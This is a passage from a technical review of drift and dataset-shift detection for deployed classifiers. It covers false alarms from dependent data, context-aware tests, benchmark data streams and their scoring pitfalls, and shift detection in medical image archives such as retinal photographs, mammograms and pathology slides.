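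The correlation between neighbouring cases did not reliably give the right correction. For recall on the electricity data, the formula with r gave an inflation factor of 5.3, but the factor calculated from correlations over up to 1,500 steps was 20.8. For the airlines data, the formula gave too large a factor, 3.1 instead of 2.4. Estimating the correction from a 600-step warm-up period missed the longer correlations and left false alarms in 56% to 74% of runs. A hospital with only a few weeks of reference data could have the same problem.

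Dependence explains only part of the 68% to 99%. Both streams also changed over time, and Prati and de Faria could not separate this real drift from the dependence, so some of the alarms they counted as false may have been correct. They measured almost no inflation on a third data set, of network attacks, but those records were not in chronological order.

Dependence can also make rare cases arrive in bursts. Prati and de Faria simulated two rare classes that arrived this way, each making up about 8% of cases. A window of 60 cases contained none of a given class about 58% of the time, compared with less than 1% if cases arrived independently. An ordinary detector could wrongly flag both the gaps and the bursts as changes in disease frequency.

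### Weekdays and winters

Suppose outpatients make up 60% of a hospital's X-rays on weekdays and 10% on weekends. A test that compares each day's X-rays with a reference sample from the whole week would raise an alarm on most Saturdays and Sundays, or about 100 days a year. More X-rays per day would make these alarms more regular, because the patient mix really does differ on weekends. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, note that people often respond by making the detector less sensitive, which also makes it worse at finding the changes that matter.

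Testing a whole week of data at a time removes most of the weekday effect but lengthens the detection delay. It does not remove the effect of winter, when pneumonia is more common and the mix of patients changes for months.

If labels arrive quickly enough, the hospital can monitor recall and specificity separately, since neither depends on how common the disease is as long as the disease looks the same. In simulations where only the frequency of the classes changed, Prati and de Faria found that detectors monitoring these rates separately raised no more false alarms than usual. For DDM, which they ran on the overall error rate, the share of runs with a false alarm was up to 70 percentage points higher when the classifier made errors more often in one class than the other.

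### Comparing with the same season

A monitor without labels can compare this January with last January. The main drawback is a smaller reference sample. A service with 500 images a week has about 2,000 from one January and 26,000 from a full year. If the share of women in the images rises from 50% to 55%, using the smaller reference lowers a weekly test's sensitivity by about eight percentage points.

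A single earlier winter also doesn't show how much winters vary. If influenza peaked in February last year and peaks in January this year, the monitor may raise an alarm even though both winters were normal. It can also miss a fault that was already present last January, or one that returns every year, such as a setting that staff change over the holidays. After a permanent change in March, such as a new scanner, it may raise alarms for a year, until the reference includes images from the new machine.

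Block permutation deals with dependence within short periods. The analyst shuffles whole weeks instead of individual images, so that a patient's repeated images and the weekday pattern mostly stay together, but each week then counts as only one observation. With one new week and four reference weeks, there are five ways to choose which week is "new", so the p-value can't be lower than 20% and the monitor can never raise an alarm at the 5% level. With 52 reference weeks, the lowest possible p-value is 1.9%. A Bonferroni correction for 14 outputs requires a p-value of 0.36% or lower, which would take more than five years of reference data.

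Shuffling weeks from a whole year also treats January and July as interchangeable. If a fault hid most signs of pneumonia in a January week, that week might look like an ordinary July week and raise no alarm. Shuffling only winter weeks avoids this but leaves even fewer blocks.

Evidence from a related method suggests that block resampling needs long records when dependence is strong. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) describes a way to test whether a dependent series fits a given type of distribution by resampling blocks of it. In simulations where the correlation between neighbouring observations was about 0.7 or more, the p-values were reliable only with more than about 200 observations. Under the inflation formula, 200 observations with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 35 independent ones.

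### Context-aware tests

Cobb and Van Looveren developed a test that allows for expected changes. The user gives each case a context, such as the time of day, and the test raises an alarm only for differences that a change of context can't explain. In their example, a model classifies animal photographs taken by day and by night. A night-time batch of only wolves and owls shouldn't cause an alarm, but a daytime batch that includes owls should.

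The test sets aside a quarter of the new cases and uses only their contexts. For each of these contexts, it compares new and reference cases with similar contexts, using a weighted form of MMD, and then averages the results. It reassigns the labels "new" and "reference" at random, using the estimated probability that a case with a given context is new. An ordinary permutation test ignores context and would move night photographs into the daytime sample.

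In one experiment, the monitored value depended on the context in the same way throughout, but the new data covered a narrower range of contexts, as data from one night covers only part of a full day. Each sample had 1,000 cases. When the contexts were half as spread out as in the reference data, an ordinary MMD test gave p-values of 0.04 or less in at least 96 of 100 runs, which were false alarms by the user's standard. The context-aware test's p-values stayed close to uniform, as they should for a calibrated test.

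A simpler method, which selects reference cases with a similar mix of contexts and then runs ordinary MMD, also kept false alarms roughly under control in this experiment. It was less sensitive to real changes, especially when the new contexts fell into two separate groups, because it still compared cases across the two groups. It was also miscalibrated when the context was a set of six class probabilities from an image classifier.

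That image experiment used six broad classes, and the researchers changed the kinds of object within some of them. When only one or two classes had changed, the context-aware test was more sensitive than ordinary MMD, even though the context-aware test ignored changes in how often the model predicted each class. When three or more had changed, the two tests were about equally sensitive.

The choice of context determines which shifts the test ignores. If a hospital uses ethnic group as the context, the test ignores a rise in the proportion of patients from any group. In the retinal archive of Koch and colleagues, a rise in the proportion of patients from the worst-served group would increase the number of missed referrals. If the context is the model's own prediction, the test ignores a rise in predicted pneumonia as long as the new images resemble earlier ones with the same prediction. A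 scanner fault that made healthy lungs look like typical pneumonia could therefore go unnoticed.

The reference data also has to contain every context in the new data. A hospital that uses outdoor temperature as the context has no reference cases to compare with during its first severe heatwave. The method still assumes that cases are independent once the context is known, so a patient who has an X-ray every morning can cause false alarms.

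## Recorded data streams from industry and sensors

The electricity and airline records in the previous section belong to a small group of data streams that researchers repeatedly use to score shift detectors. Each stream is a long table whose rows a model processes in order. The rows come from real markets, sensors and surveys, so most of the changes are natural, but researchers seldom know when they happened.

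In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) counted more than 300 ordinary classification data sets in one popular repository, but found no public collection of real streams with detailed descriptions. Researchers often design a detector for one kind of change, such as a sudden one, then test it on a stream that may not contain that kind. Souza and colleagues therefore assembled a repository of 27 data sets, including most of those below.

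### What the standard streams contain

| Stream | Content | Rows | Order of rows | Known date of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Price movements in New South Wales | 45,312 | Half-hourly from May 1996 | 2 May 1997 |
| Airlines | Flights, delayed or on time | About 540,000 | By date, over four weeks | Weekends |
| Forest cover | Tree type on plots of land in the US | 581,012 | Not by time | None |
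| Poker | Hands of cards | 829,201 or 1,025,010 | Not by time | None |
| Gas | Chemical sensor readings for six gases | 13,910 | Unclear | None |
| Power supply | Load at an Italian electricity company | 29,928 | Hourly | None |
| Weather | Days with and without rain | 18,159 | Daily, over 50 years | None |
| Insects | Insects flying past an optical sensor | 24,150 to 79,986 in five versions | Arranged by temperature | Exact in one of the five versions |

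Several of these long datasets are not in chronological order. Souza and colleagues cite forest cover as data with a logical order that isn't chronological. In another of their examples, the rows describe successive sections of a road surface, and the time of each measurement is irrelevant. A detector may still raise alarms on such data, but its delay in rows can't be converted into days.

The versions of the poker and gas data used in *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) seem to have a logical order, although Souza and colleagues cite both datasets as having none. The paper compared a model trained once, on the first 1,000 rows, with one retrained at regular intervals on the latest 1,000. If the rows were in random order, the two should do about equally well. But retraining raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with the true labels beyond chance, from 0.15 to 0.60 on the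 poker data and from 0.38 to 0.54 on the gas data. The rules of poker do not change, so someone probably sorted the hands while preparing the stream. The gas data come from research on ageing sensors, which would explain why old readings were a poor guide to new ones.

Neighbouring rows are also very similar in some streams. The electricity label records whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours, so it often stays the same for hours. Predicting the previous label again is right about 85% of the time on this stream and about 95% of the time on forest cover. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the electricity data therefore does worse than this rule. Classifier errors also tend to come in runs, which adds to the false alarms from dependent data described in the previous section.

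One of the eight input columns in the usual electricity file is the date, which causes a further problem for detectors that monitor inputs. Souza and colleagues point out that a column that only increases differs between any two periods. A KS test on the date will therefore raise an alarm however stable the market is. They make a similar point about research on fish, where a test will detect any consistent change in water temperature, even one too small to affect how the fish behave.

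### Insects at controlled temperatures

Souza and colleagues built 11 new streams to provide changes with known causes. An optical sensor in an insect trap measured the flight of species that spread disease, and a classifier had to identify each insect. An insect's wingbeat frequency depends on temperature, which the researchers controlled but left out of the data. A classifier trained at one temperature can confuse species at another, because one species in warm air may beat its wings at the same rate as a different species in cool air.

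The researchers then arranged the recordings by temperature to produce different patterns of change. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) describes five versions with equally common classes. In the abrupt version, which has 52,848 rows, the temperature jumps between stable periods. In the gradual and incremental versions, the temperature changes constantly, so they have no stable period in which to count false alarms. Two longer versions combine incremental change with sudden jumps or with a return to earlier temperatures.

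The data capture real insects and the real effect of temperature on them, but in an artificial order. In the wild, temperature changes along with the time of day and the mix of species. Souza and colleagues show that *Culex quinquefasciatus* mosquitoes abruptly stop flying at dawn and start again at dusk. A trap records almost nothing in between while the air continues to warm or cool, so the data can appear to jump even when the temperature changes smoothly. Timestamps would reveal the gap. Arranging the recordings by temperature removes such gaps and probably also much of the similarity between insects recorded in the same hour. Equal class sizes remove changes in how common each species is. False-alarm rates on the abrupt version may therefore be lower than in an outdoor trap.

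### Two real changes with known dates

In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested detectors on two changes whose timing an earlier analysis had identified. The first, in electricity data, occurred on 2 May 1997, when New South Wales began to trade wholesale electricity with neighbouring regions and three previously constant columns started to vary. A simple check for values absent from the reference data would detect this almost immediately, so the harder task is to avoid alarms before that date. The second change, in airline data, is the difference between weekday and weekend flights, which an airline would expect and not want an alarm about.

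The electricity reference data ran from 7 May 1996 to 15 April 1997, about two weeks before the change, and the researchers then tested one week at a time. For the airline data, they used Monday and Tuesday as the reference and counted an alarm on Wednesday or Thursday as false. With only two unshifted test batches in each stream, the false-alarm rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

They compared five detectors that monitor a classifier's errors, and so need labels immediately, with 16 set-ups that use only the inputs. Two of the 16 ran ordinary statistical tests. The other 14 divided the input space into cells and measured how much the share of cases in each cell had changed, using one of seven distances, with or without first compressing the data. The table compares these with ADWIN, the most accurate of the five that use labels. It also includes three simulated streams, which the researchers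 generated ten times each.

| Stream | ADWIN (uses labels) | 16 set-ups without labels |
|---|---|---|
| SEA, simulated | Always alarmed in the right batch, no false alarms | 14 found the change in all ten runs, with false alarms in 10–40% of unshifted batches |
| Agrawal 1, simulated | The same | 3 found it in all ten runs, with false alarms in 32–41% |
| Agrawal 2, simulated | The same | 7 found it in all ten runs, with false alarms in 15–30% |
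| Electricity | Alarmed in the right week, no false alarms | 1 did the same, 1 never alarmed, 14 alarmed in every unshifted week |
| Airlines | Alarmed on Friday, but also on one or both unshifted days | 14 alarmed on every unshifted day, 2 never alarmed |

The 14 set-ups that alarmed in every unshifted week of the electricity data also alarmed in the week of the change. This gives them a perfect latency score of zero, but they would have alarmed that week anyway. The one set-up that made no mistakes on the electricity data never alarmed on the airline data. With 16 set-ups and only about three weeks that mattered, one set-up could have got the electricity data right by luck.

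Some of the false alarms may reflect real differences. A week in April differs from a reference that covers nearly a whole year, and Wednesday's flights may differ from Monday's and Tuesday's.

The simulated streams put detectors without labels at a disadvantage, because both generators create a shift by changing the rule that assigns the labels. The inputs change only if the researchers then balance the two classes, since the new rule alters which cases they have to add or remove. When Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues made one class twice as common as the other, nearly all the label-free set-ups they retested missed the change in some runs, and several missed it in most. If the generator had stopped balancing the classes, the inputs would not have changed, and raising no alarm would have been correct.

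When classes were unequal in size, ADWIN still raised no false alarms, but its alarms also came late, usually about 80% of the way through the test batches rather than in the correct batch. When a change was spread over 10,000 rows or more, detectors that used labels raised false alarms in up to 100% of unshifted batches.

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, list a tendency to raise false alarms among the drawbacks of detectors that monitor the data distribution. The electricity and airline results fit this description. But monitoring a classifier's errors is no substitute if the aim is to notice changes in a process because, as Hinder and colleagues argue, a model's errors are too loosely linked to changes in the data. For example, a broken sensor does not affect accuracy if the model barely uses its readings.

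### How retraining rewards false alarms

Most real streams have no record of when the data changed, so researchers often score detectors indirectly. They retrain a classifier on recent labelled rows after every alarm and measure its accuracy over the whole stream. A better detector should lead to a more accurate classifier.

A 2021 study by Cerqueira and colleagues shows what is wrong with this reasoning. Their detector, STUDD, trains a second model (the "student") to imitate the predictions of the deployed model (the "teacher"), and raises an alarm when the imitation gets worse. It needs no labels to raise an alarm, but it requests 1,000 labelled rows after each alarm. The table gives the results on the electricity data, with the number of alarms calculated from the share of labels each method requested.

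| Method | Labels needed to raise an alarm | Retrainings | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | – | 0 | 0.28 |
| STUDD | No | 7 | 0.40 |
| KS test on outputs, fixed reference | No | 23 | 0.46 |
| Page-Hinkley test on errors | Yes | 32 | 0.49 |
| KS test on outputs, moving reference | No | 19 | 0.51 |
| KS test on each input | No | 44 | 0.52 |
| Retrain every 1,000 rows | – | 44 | 0.52 |

The KS test on the inputs has the best score of any detector, but it raised an alarm almost every time it could. Its classifier did exactly as well as one retrained on a fixed schedule without any detector. If the file included the date column, that alone would explain the constant alarms. The same test raised at most one alarm in 150,000 rows of a credit-scoring data set.

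False alarms improve the score because any retraining gives the classifier fresh labels. A thousand rows of electricity data cover about three weeks, and the latest three weeks usually predict tomorrow's prices better than data from a year ago, whether or not there was an abrupt change. When a detector correctly raises no alarm, the classifier misses the benefit of retraining on recent data. Across all 19 streams in the study, retraining on a fixed schedule had the best average rank for kappa of the ten methods, ahead of a detector with immediate access to every label.

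The score also leaves out the labeling work that alarms create. Each alarm requires someone to label 1,000 rows, which in a hospital might mean asking radiologists to read 1,000 images. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore compared how many labels each method used. On average, STUDD used the fewest labels of any detector, but it also had the worst average rank for kappa among them.

The trade-off between accuracy and labels depends on the settings. In *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection*, Werner, Kumar and colleagues (2023) ran STUDD and a KS test on the inputs of the forest cover data, with 5,000 rows for the initial training. The KS test led to slightly higher accuracy than retraining every 5,000 rows, with half the labels. In the 2021 study, which used 1,000 rows for training and only the first 150,000 rows of the stream, the KS test used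 99% of the labels. STUDD used 3% of the labels in the 2023 experiment and 12% in the 2021 one.

Lift-per-drift, a measure meant to correct the bias, divides the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms. With kappa in place of accuracy, STUDD gains 0.12 with seven alarms on the electricity data, or 0.017 per alarm, while the KS test on the inputs gains 0.24 with 44 alarms, or 0.005 per alarm. The KS test has the larger total gain, but STUDD ranks higher on this measure. The measure can also penalise a detector for finding more changes. A detector that raises one alarm and improves accuracy by five percentage points scores 5, while one that finds ten real changes and improves accuracy by 30 points scores 3. Lukats and colleagues also report problems with lift-per-drift.

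### Benchmarking detectors that never use labels

Lukats and colleagues wanted to compare detectors that need no labels at any stage, including training. Of the 61 publications they found, only ten described a suitable detector in enough detail to reproduce. Twenty-one of the others described methods that needed labels at some stage, and 12 lacked both pseudocode and a mathematical definition. Two of the remaining ten detectors were too slow to test thoroughly, and a third's results depended mostly on which columns it happened to select.

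The researchers ran the other seven detectors on 11 real streams. They recommend three of these detectors, depending on which score matters most to the user. D3 is a classifier two-sample test that compares two moving windows. The Image-Based Drift Detector, which also works on data other than images, measures the mean squared difference between old and new data and sets its threshold by shuffling the reference data. Semi-Parametric Log-Likelihood fits a mixture of normal distributions to the reference data and checks how well new cases match that mixture.

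Only the abrupt insect stream allowed Lukats and colleagues to measure false alarms and delay directly. They combined these in the mean time ratio:

MTR = (mean time between false alarms / mean detection delay) × (1 − share of changes missed)

If a detector's false alarms are 5,000 rows apart on average, its mean delay is 250 rows and it misses one change in five, its score is (5,000 / 250) × 0.8 = 16. Doubling the false alarms while halving the delay leaves the score unchanged, but few hospitals would accept that trade if the delay was already short. Detectors with the fewest false alarms (zero or one) get no score, because there is no interval between false alarms to measure.

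### Scores with a deadline

The 2026 benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues added four kinds of shift to seven real data sets. An alarm counts as correct if it occurs between the start of a shift and a fixed number of rows after the shift ends, and as false otherwise. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of shifts detected, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. Unlike retraining accuracy, the F1 score penalises false alarms directly.

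The next table gives average F1 scores for abrupt shifts. The last row gives the calculated score for a detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm once every acceptable window length. It never misses a shift, but nearly all of its alarms are false.

| Detector | Uses labels | High values of one input removed | Columns reordered | One class made rarer | One class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
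| SEED | Yes | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| ADWIN | Yes | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| GMA | Yes | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| STUDD | No | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| ABCD(X) | No | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Alarm at fixed intervals | – | About 0.10 | About 0.10 | About 0.10 | About 0.10 |

GMA, which monitors a moving average of the classifier's errors, detected 97% to 100% of these shifts but did little better overall than the regular alarm. For gradual shifts, the acceptable windows are twice as long, and about 11% of regularly spaced alarms would be correct by chance, but only 7% to 8% of GMA's alarms were correct. STUDD did no better than the regular alarm when the researchers relabelled a class, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

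Even SEED, the most consistent detector in the benchmark, scored low on everything except reordered columns. A detector's score can also depend heavily on the classifier it monitors. For relabelling on the electricity data, Cerqueira and colleagues found that detectors ranked largely the same across five classifiers, but the Page-Hinkley test scored between 0 and 0.06 with four of them and 0.78 with the fifth.

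The benchmark measures speed by normalised detection time, which is the delay from the start of the shift divided by the maximum acceptable delay after its end. For an abrupt shift, 0 means an immediate alarm and 1 means an alarm at the deadline. The benchmark's gradual shifts last as long as the maximum acceptable delay, so an alarm at the deadline gives a value of 2. The measure excludes missed shifts, so a detector that finds one shift in 50 immediately and misses the rest gets a perfect score of 0. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore advise reading this measure together with the share of shifts detected.

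Dividing by the maximum delay lets readers compare streams of different lengths, but it hides how long the delay would be in practice. The researchers based the maximum mainly on the length of each data set. It is 2,500 rows for the electricity data (52 days of half-hourly prices) and 1,500 rows for the weather data (about four years). Because they shuffled the rows, nobody experienced these delays. A hospital using the same method on its own records would have to base the maximum on how long it could tolerate an undetected fault.

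Evaluating a detector would also require knowing when each shift began. Lukats and colleagues give the recalibration of a drifting sensor as an example of a sudden change. A factory's maintenance log might show the day a technician recalibrated the sensor, but not the day its readings began to drift. The framework by Cerqueira and colleagues can accept alarms up to a chosen number of rows before the recorded start, but a longer allowance will count more false alarms as correct.

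## Medical image archives resampled to imitate changes of scanner, site, staining and patients

An image archive with good patient records lets researchers use real images and know when a shift began. They draw the reference data from the whole archive and the new data from part of it, such as images from women or from one scanner. The difference between the two groups is real, but the shifts are still simulated because the researchers choose their timing and strength.

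### Eight shifts in retinal photographs

The largest study of this kind, by Koch and colleagues, used 130,486 retinal photographs of 31,805 patients in California. Their grading model sorted the photographs into five grades of diabetic eye disease. They compared a classifier two-sample test, an MMD test that uses a neural network to learn its kernel from sample images, and KS tests on the grading model's outputs (a form of BBSD).

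For each shift, the new sample contained only one kind of image. The table gives the classifier test's results with 500 test images. The training images column shows how many images the test needed from each of the two periods. The last column shows the share of patients needing referral that the grading model caught in each group. In the whole archive, it caught 66%.

| New sample contains only | Share of the reference data | Training images | Detection rate | Grading model's sensitivity |
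|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of merely adequate quality | 40% | 500 | 100% | 66% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 10% | 500 | 100% | 82% |
| Women | 60% | 30,000 | 79% | 66% |
| Latin American patients | 70% | 2,000 | Close to 100% | 66% |
| White patients | 11% | 100 | 100% | 54% |
| Patients of African descent | 8% | 500 | 100% | 63% |
| Asian patients | 6% | 500 | 100% | 60% |
| Images too poor to grade | 0% | 100 | 100% | Not measurable |

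Images too poor to grade were the easiest to detect because the reference data contained none. Fifty test images were enough for the classifier test and the KS tests, which brought the classifier's total to 150 images per side. The MMD and KS tests missed the shift to Latin American patients, which was harder to detect than shifts to other ethnic groups because these patients already made up 70% of the archive.

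Only the classifier test detected the change to all women, and with 1,000 training images its detection rate was no better than its false-alarm rate. Experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but a hospital that records sex could detect a rise in the share of women from 60% to 100% with about a dozen patients in each sample, by the formula for comparing two proportions. Missing the shift would have done little harm in this archive, since the grading model caught 66% of referable disease in both sexes.

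The classifier needed fewer training images to detect the shift to White patients than any other ethnic shift. That shift would have lowered the model's sensitivity by 12 percentage points. Koch and colleagues did not simulate a shift towards Native American patients, for whom the model's sensitivity was lowest, at 50%. That figure comes from 261 test images. If about 15% of them showed referable disease, as in the whole archive, sensitivity was measured on only about 40 images, and the true value could be between about 34% and 66%.

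When both samples came from the same data, all three detectors raised false alarms at roughly the intended rate of 5%. But each sample of 500 images was drawn at random from a test set of 26,150, so few images came from the same patient as another and the images were close to independent. A clinic, by contrast, often photographs both eyes of a patient on the same day.

### Network size, image size and shift strength

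Koch and colleagues also varied the classifier's network and the image size, using 1,000 training images from each period. The next table gives detection rates for the quality shift. ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 are standard image networks with 50 and 18 layers.

| Detector | 50 test images | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, ResNet-50, 512 × 512 pixels | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Classifier, ResNet-18 | 41% | 74% | 96% | 99% |
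| Classifier, ResNet-50, 96 × 96 pixels | 23% | 45% | 66% | 98% |
| Classifier, small network with four convolutional layers | 8% | 6% | 13% | 18% |
| MMD, 96 × 96 pixels | 12% | 15% | 15% | 42% |

Sensitivity fell at 96 × 96 pixels, possibly because shrinking the images removes some of the fine detail that distinguishes a sharp photograph from a blurred one. The small network lost almost all of its sensitivity.

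Koch and colleagues suggest that the classifier test did best because researchers have long experience training classifiers, but the choice of network may explain more of its advantage. Their MMD test used a network similar to the small one in the table, and with 500 test images it detected the shift more often than the small classifier did. The results therefore don't show that a classifier test is better than MMD when both use a good network.

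To test weaker shifts, the researchers made low-quality images 5, 10 or 100 times as likely to enter the new sample. Detection rates fell as the shift became weaker, most of all for the MMD and KS tests. But if "low-quality" refers to the 40% of images graded as adequate, even the weakest shift, a factor of 5, would raise their share to 77%. That 37-point rise would be more than seven times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%.

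### Waiting for training images

The classifier and MMD tests need images from after the shift for training as well as testing. A service that takes 500 images a week would need two weeks to collect the 1,000 images for the quality shift and 61 weeks to collect the 30,500 for the change to all-female patients.

The KS tests can start immediately because they use only the grading model's outputs, whereas the classifier test first needs 500 training images. With 100 test images, both detected every shift to patients with other eye diseases. At 500 images a week, collecting the necessary images would take less than two days for the KS tests and more than eight days for the classifier test.

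### Scanners, sex and disease frequency

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) passed images through an existing encoder (a network that turns an image into a list of numbers), reduced the result to 32 numbers, and ran MMD on those. They compared this with KS tests on a diagnostic model's outputs, repeating each comparison 200 times. They left out classifier tests because each new window would require training another classifier.

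The data covered mammograms from six scanners in the US, chest X-rays from two scanners in Spain, another set of chest X-rays from the US, and retinal photographs from three countries. Most of the new samples still contained a mix of groups. In one shift, for example, the share of mammography exams from the main scanner fell from 79% to 55%.

The tests on outputs were better than the tests on image features at detecting changes in disease frequency, but worse at detecting changes of scanner or patients. With 250 mammography exams of four images each, the output tests detected 25% of scanner shifts, while the feature tests detected at least 80%, except with an untrained encoder. Changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients barely affected the diagnostic model's outputs, and the output tests detected fewer than 5% of these changes.

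The feature tests did best with self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels, for example by matching two altered copies of the same picture. With 250 chest X-rays, tests using these encoders detected an average of 85% of the changes in the share of women. Tests using supervised encoders, which learn from labelled images, did worse. In the American X-rays, they missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% even with the largest samples. An encoder trained only on ordinary photographs sometimes did better than one trained on the kind of medical image being tested.

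These results differ from MMD's poor performance in the retinal study, probably because the encoders were better. Such encoders also remove most of the delay, since a hospital can install one before any shift occurs.

Roschewitz and colleagues combined the output and feature tests with a Bonferroni correction. In the published version of their paper, they report detection rates for three shifts in 1,000 Spanish chest X-rays: a rise in pneumonia from 4% to 20%, a change in the share of women, and a change in the mix of scanners. The average detection rate was 60% for the output tests, 88% for the feature tests and nearly 100% for the combination. This suggests that a hospital that doesn't know which shift to expect should monitor both outputs and features.

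A hospital may not need to analyse the images to detect a shift in a recorded attribute. Comparing scanner names would detect the fall from 79% to 55% with 80% sensitivity, using about 56 exams in each group. The feature tests are more useful for changes that nobody records, such as a new setting in the image-processing software.

False-alarm rates were close to 5% except on the mammograms, where the output tests had somewhat higher rates. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to chance differences between small samples when some classes are rare, but a valid test already allows for such differences. Another possible reason is that an ordinary KS test treats the four images from an exam as independent, although they resemble each other. For the MMD test, the researchers kept each exam's images together when they shuffled the data, and its false-alarm rate on mammograms stayed near 5%.

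### Naming the shift

An alarm is more useful if it indicates the right response. If pneumonia has become more common, the hospital may only need to recalibrate the model's probabilities. The same adjustment after a scanner change could make them worse.

Roschewitz and colleagues therefore try to identify the type of shift after detecting it. They estimate the new disease frequency from the model's outputs and draw a new reference sample with that frequency. If the image features no longer differ, they attribute the alarm to a change in disease frequency alone. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed, and the researchers compare the outputs again. If the outputs differed before the adjustment but no longer do, they conclude that disease frequency has changed too.

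The original version of the paper reports an average accuracy of 85% for identifying a change in disease frequency from 500 images, and 95% from 1,000. The method can hardly do better than 95%, because the comparison after the adjustment has a 5% false-alarm rate, and a false alarm there makes the method misidentify the change. The published version leaves out the American X-rays and reports 91% from 500 images. With 500 images or 250 mammography exams, it reports 87% for changes in the images alone and 75% for both changes together.

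The method can't distinguish a new scanner from new patients, since both change the images, so someone still has to investigate which one caused the alarm.

### Slide scanners and staining

Pathology laboratories stain tissue before scanning it, and differences in either step change an image's colours. *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2019) measured how such differences affect a tumour classifier, using Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from five medical centres and three scanners. The classifier learned from Scanner 1 images and classified small image patches from all three scanners. The table gives the accuracy of a small network, averaged over three training runs.

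| Preparation of the images | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 | Scanner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 51.2% | 78.4% |
| Random changes of colour during training | 87.2% | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| All images translated to one centre's style | 94.5% | 83.2% | 80.9% |

Random colour changes forced the network to rely on features other than colour. Averaged across this network and a larger one, they reduced the loss of accuracy on the new scanners from 21.7 to 4.75 percentage points. Translating the images gave the best results on Scanner 1, but accuracy on the other scanners still fell by an average of about 11 points.

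The results don't separate the effect of the scanner from that of the laboratory. All the images from Scanner 2 came from one medical centre and all those from Scanner 3 came from another, so staining and patients changed along with the scanner. The sequential detector of Cobb and colleagues, which needed about 53 images to detect tissue from a new hospital, may also have responded to any of these differences.

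Stacke and colleagues proposed a measure called representation shift to estimate the loss of accuracy without labels. Each filter in the network's last convolutional layer responds to some pattern in the image. For every filter, they record the average response to each image and calculate the Wasserstein distance between the averages for the old and new images, which is the average distance the values must move to turn one distribution into the other. Representation shift is the mean of these distances over all filters. Accuracy tended to be lower when the shift was larger, but the relation was loose, partly because the layers after the filters also affect the prediction.

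The result also depends on which network layer the analyst uses to measure the shift. According to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a 2020 version calculated the measure for every layer. The measure correlated strongly with performance, but the correlation varied with the layer, the model, the data and the choice of distance.

*Towards Measuring Domain Shift in Histopathological Stain Translation in an Unsupervised Manner* (Nisar, Vasiljević and colleagues, 2022) measures domain shift without labels using PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable an image is. It reports a strong correlation between the measured shift and performance.

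A test on slides from another country gave weaker correlations. In *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023) trained ten models on Camelyon data to decide whether a whole slide contained cancer. For each model, they then correlated several shift measures with the loss of performance on 302 slides from a hospital in the other country, both as one set and divided by type of lymph node operation and type of cancer.

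| Measure | Mean correlation with the loss | Standard deviation across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance on the 64 most important patches | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Representation shift on the same patches | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Uncertainty of five models together | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Difference in one model's confidence | −0.29 | 0.46 |

The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of the features in two sets of images. A correlation of 0.70 means this distance accounts for about half of the variation in the loss. Even this figure is uncertain, because each correlation is calculated from only five comparisons (the full set and four overlapping subsets). The researchers also chose 64 patches because that number gave the best result on these same slides.

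None of the measures can distinguish harmful shifts from beneficial ones. The models did better on ductal carcinoma, the most common type of cancer in the new hospital's slides, than on slides from the original collection, so a large distance could accompany an improvement. A laboratory would also still have to choose a threshold and measure its false-alarm rate, because these studies report correlations rather than alarm rates.

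### Easy to detect, hard to interpret

A scanner can be easy to identify because it affects every image in a similar way. If a new machine shifts one feature by one standard deviation in every image, about 16 images from before the change and 16 from after it are enough for 80% sensitivity, as calculated earlier. If several features change, one image can be enough. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) set limits from American chest X-rays and then checked single images from a Spanish hospital. Their method flagged 85% of the Spanish images and about 17% of the American ones. Again, it could have detected differences in the patients as well as in the equipment.

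A shift's effect on predictions depends on whether the model uses the features that changed. Random colour changes in training did not make the Camelyon scanners more alike, so a test on raw colours would raise the same alarm for both versions of the tumour classifier, even though one lost much more accuracy than the other. Chance differences in training also affect accuracy. On Scanner 2, three runs of the larger network without colour changes had an average accuracy of 60%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

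Other kinds of scan show a similar pattern. An earlier version of the Zamzmi paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), describes a brain MRI study in which models handled new data when the scanning protocols and diseases resembled those in training, but did much worse on hospital images with different contrast between tissues. It also cites another model that performed worse on retinal scans from a different machine.

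Monitoring the model's outputs avoids some alarms about harmless scanner changes, but it can miss a harmful change if extra false positives offset extra missed cases. Roschewitz and colleagues report detection rates without the corresponding changes in accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the scanner shifts that the output tests missed would have reduced accuracy.

### Control charts for radiology images

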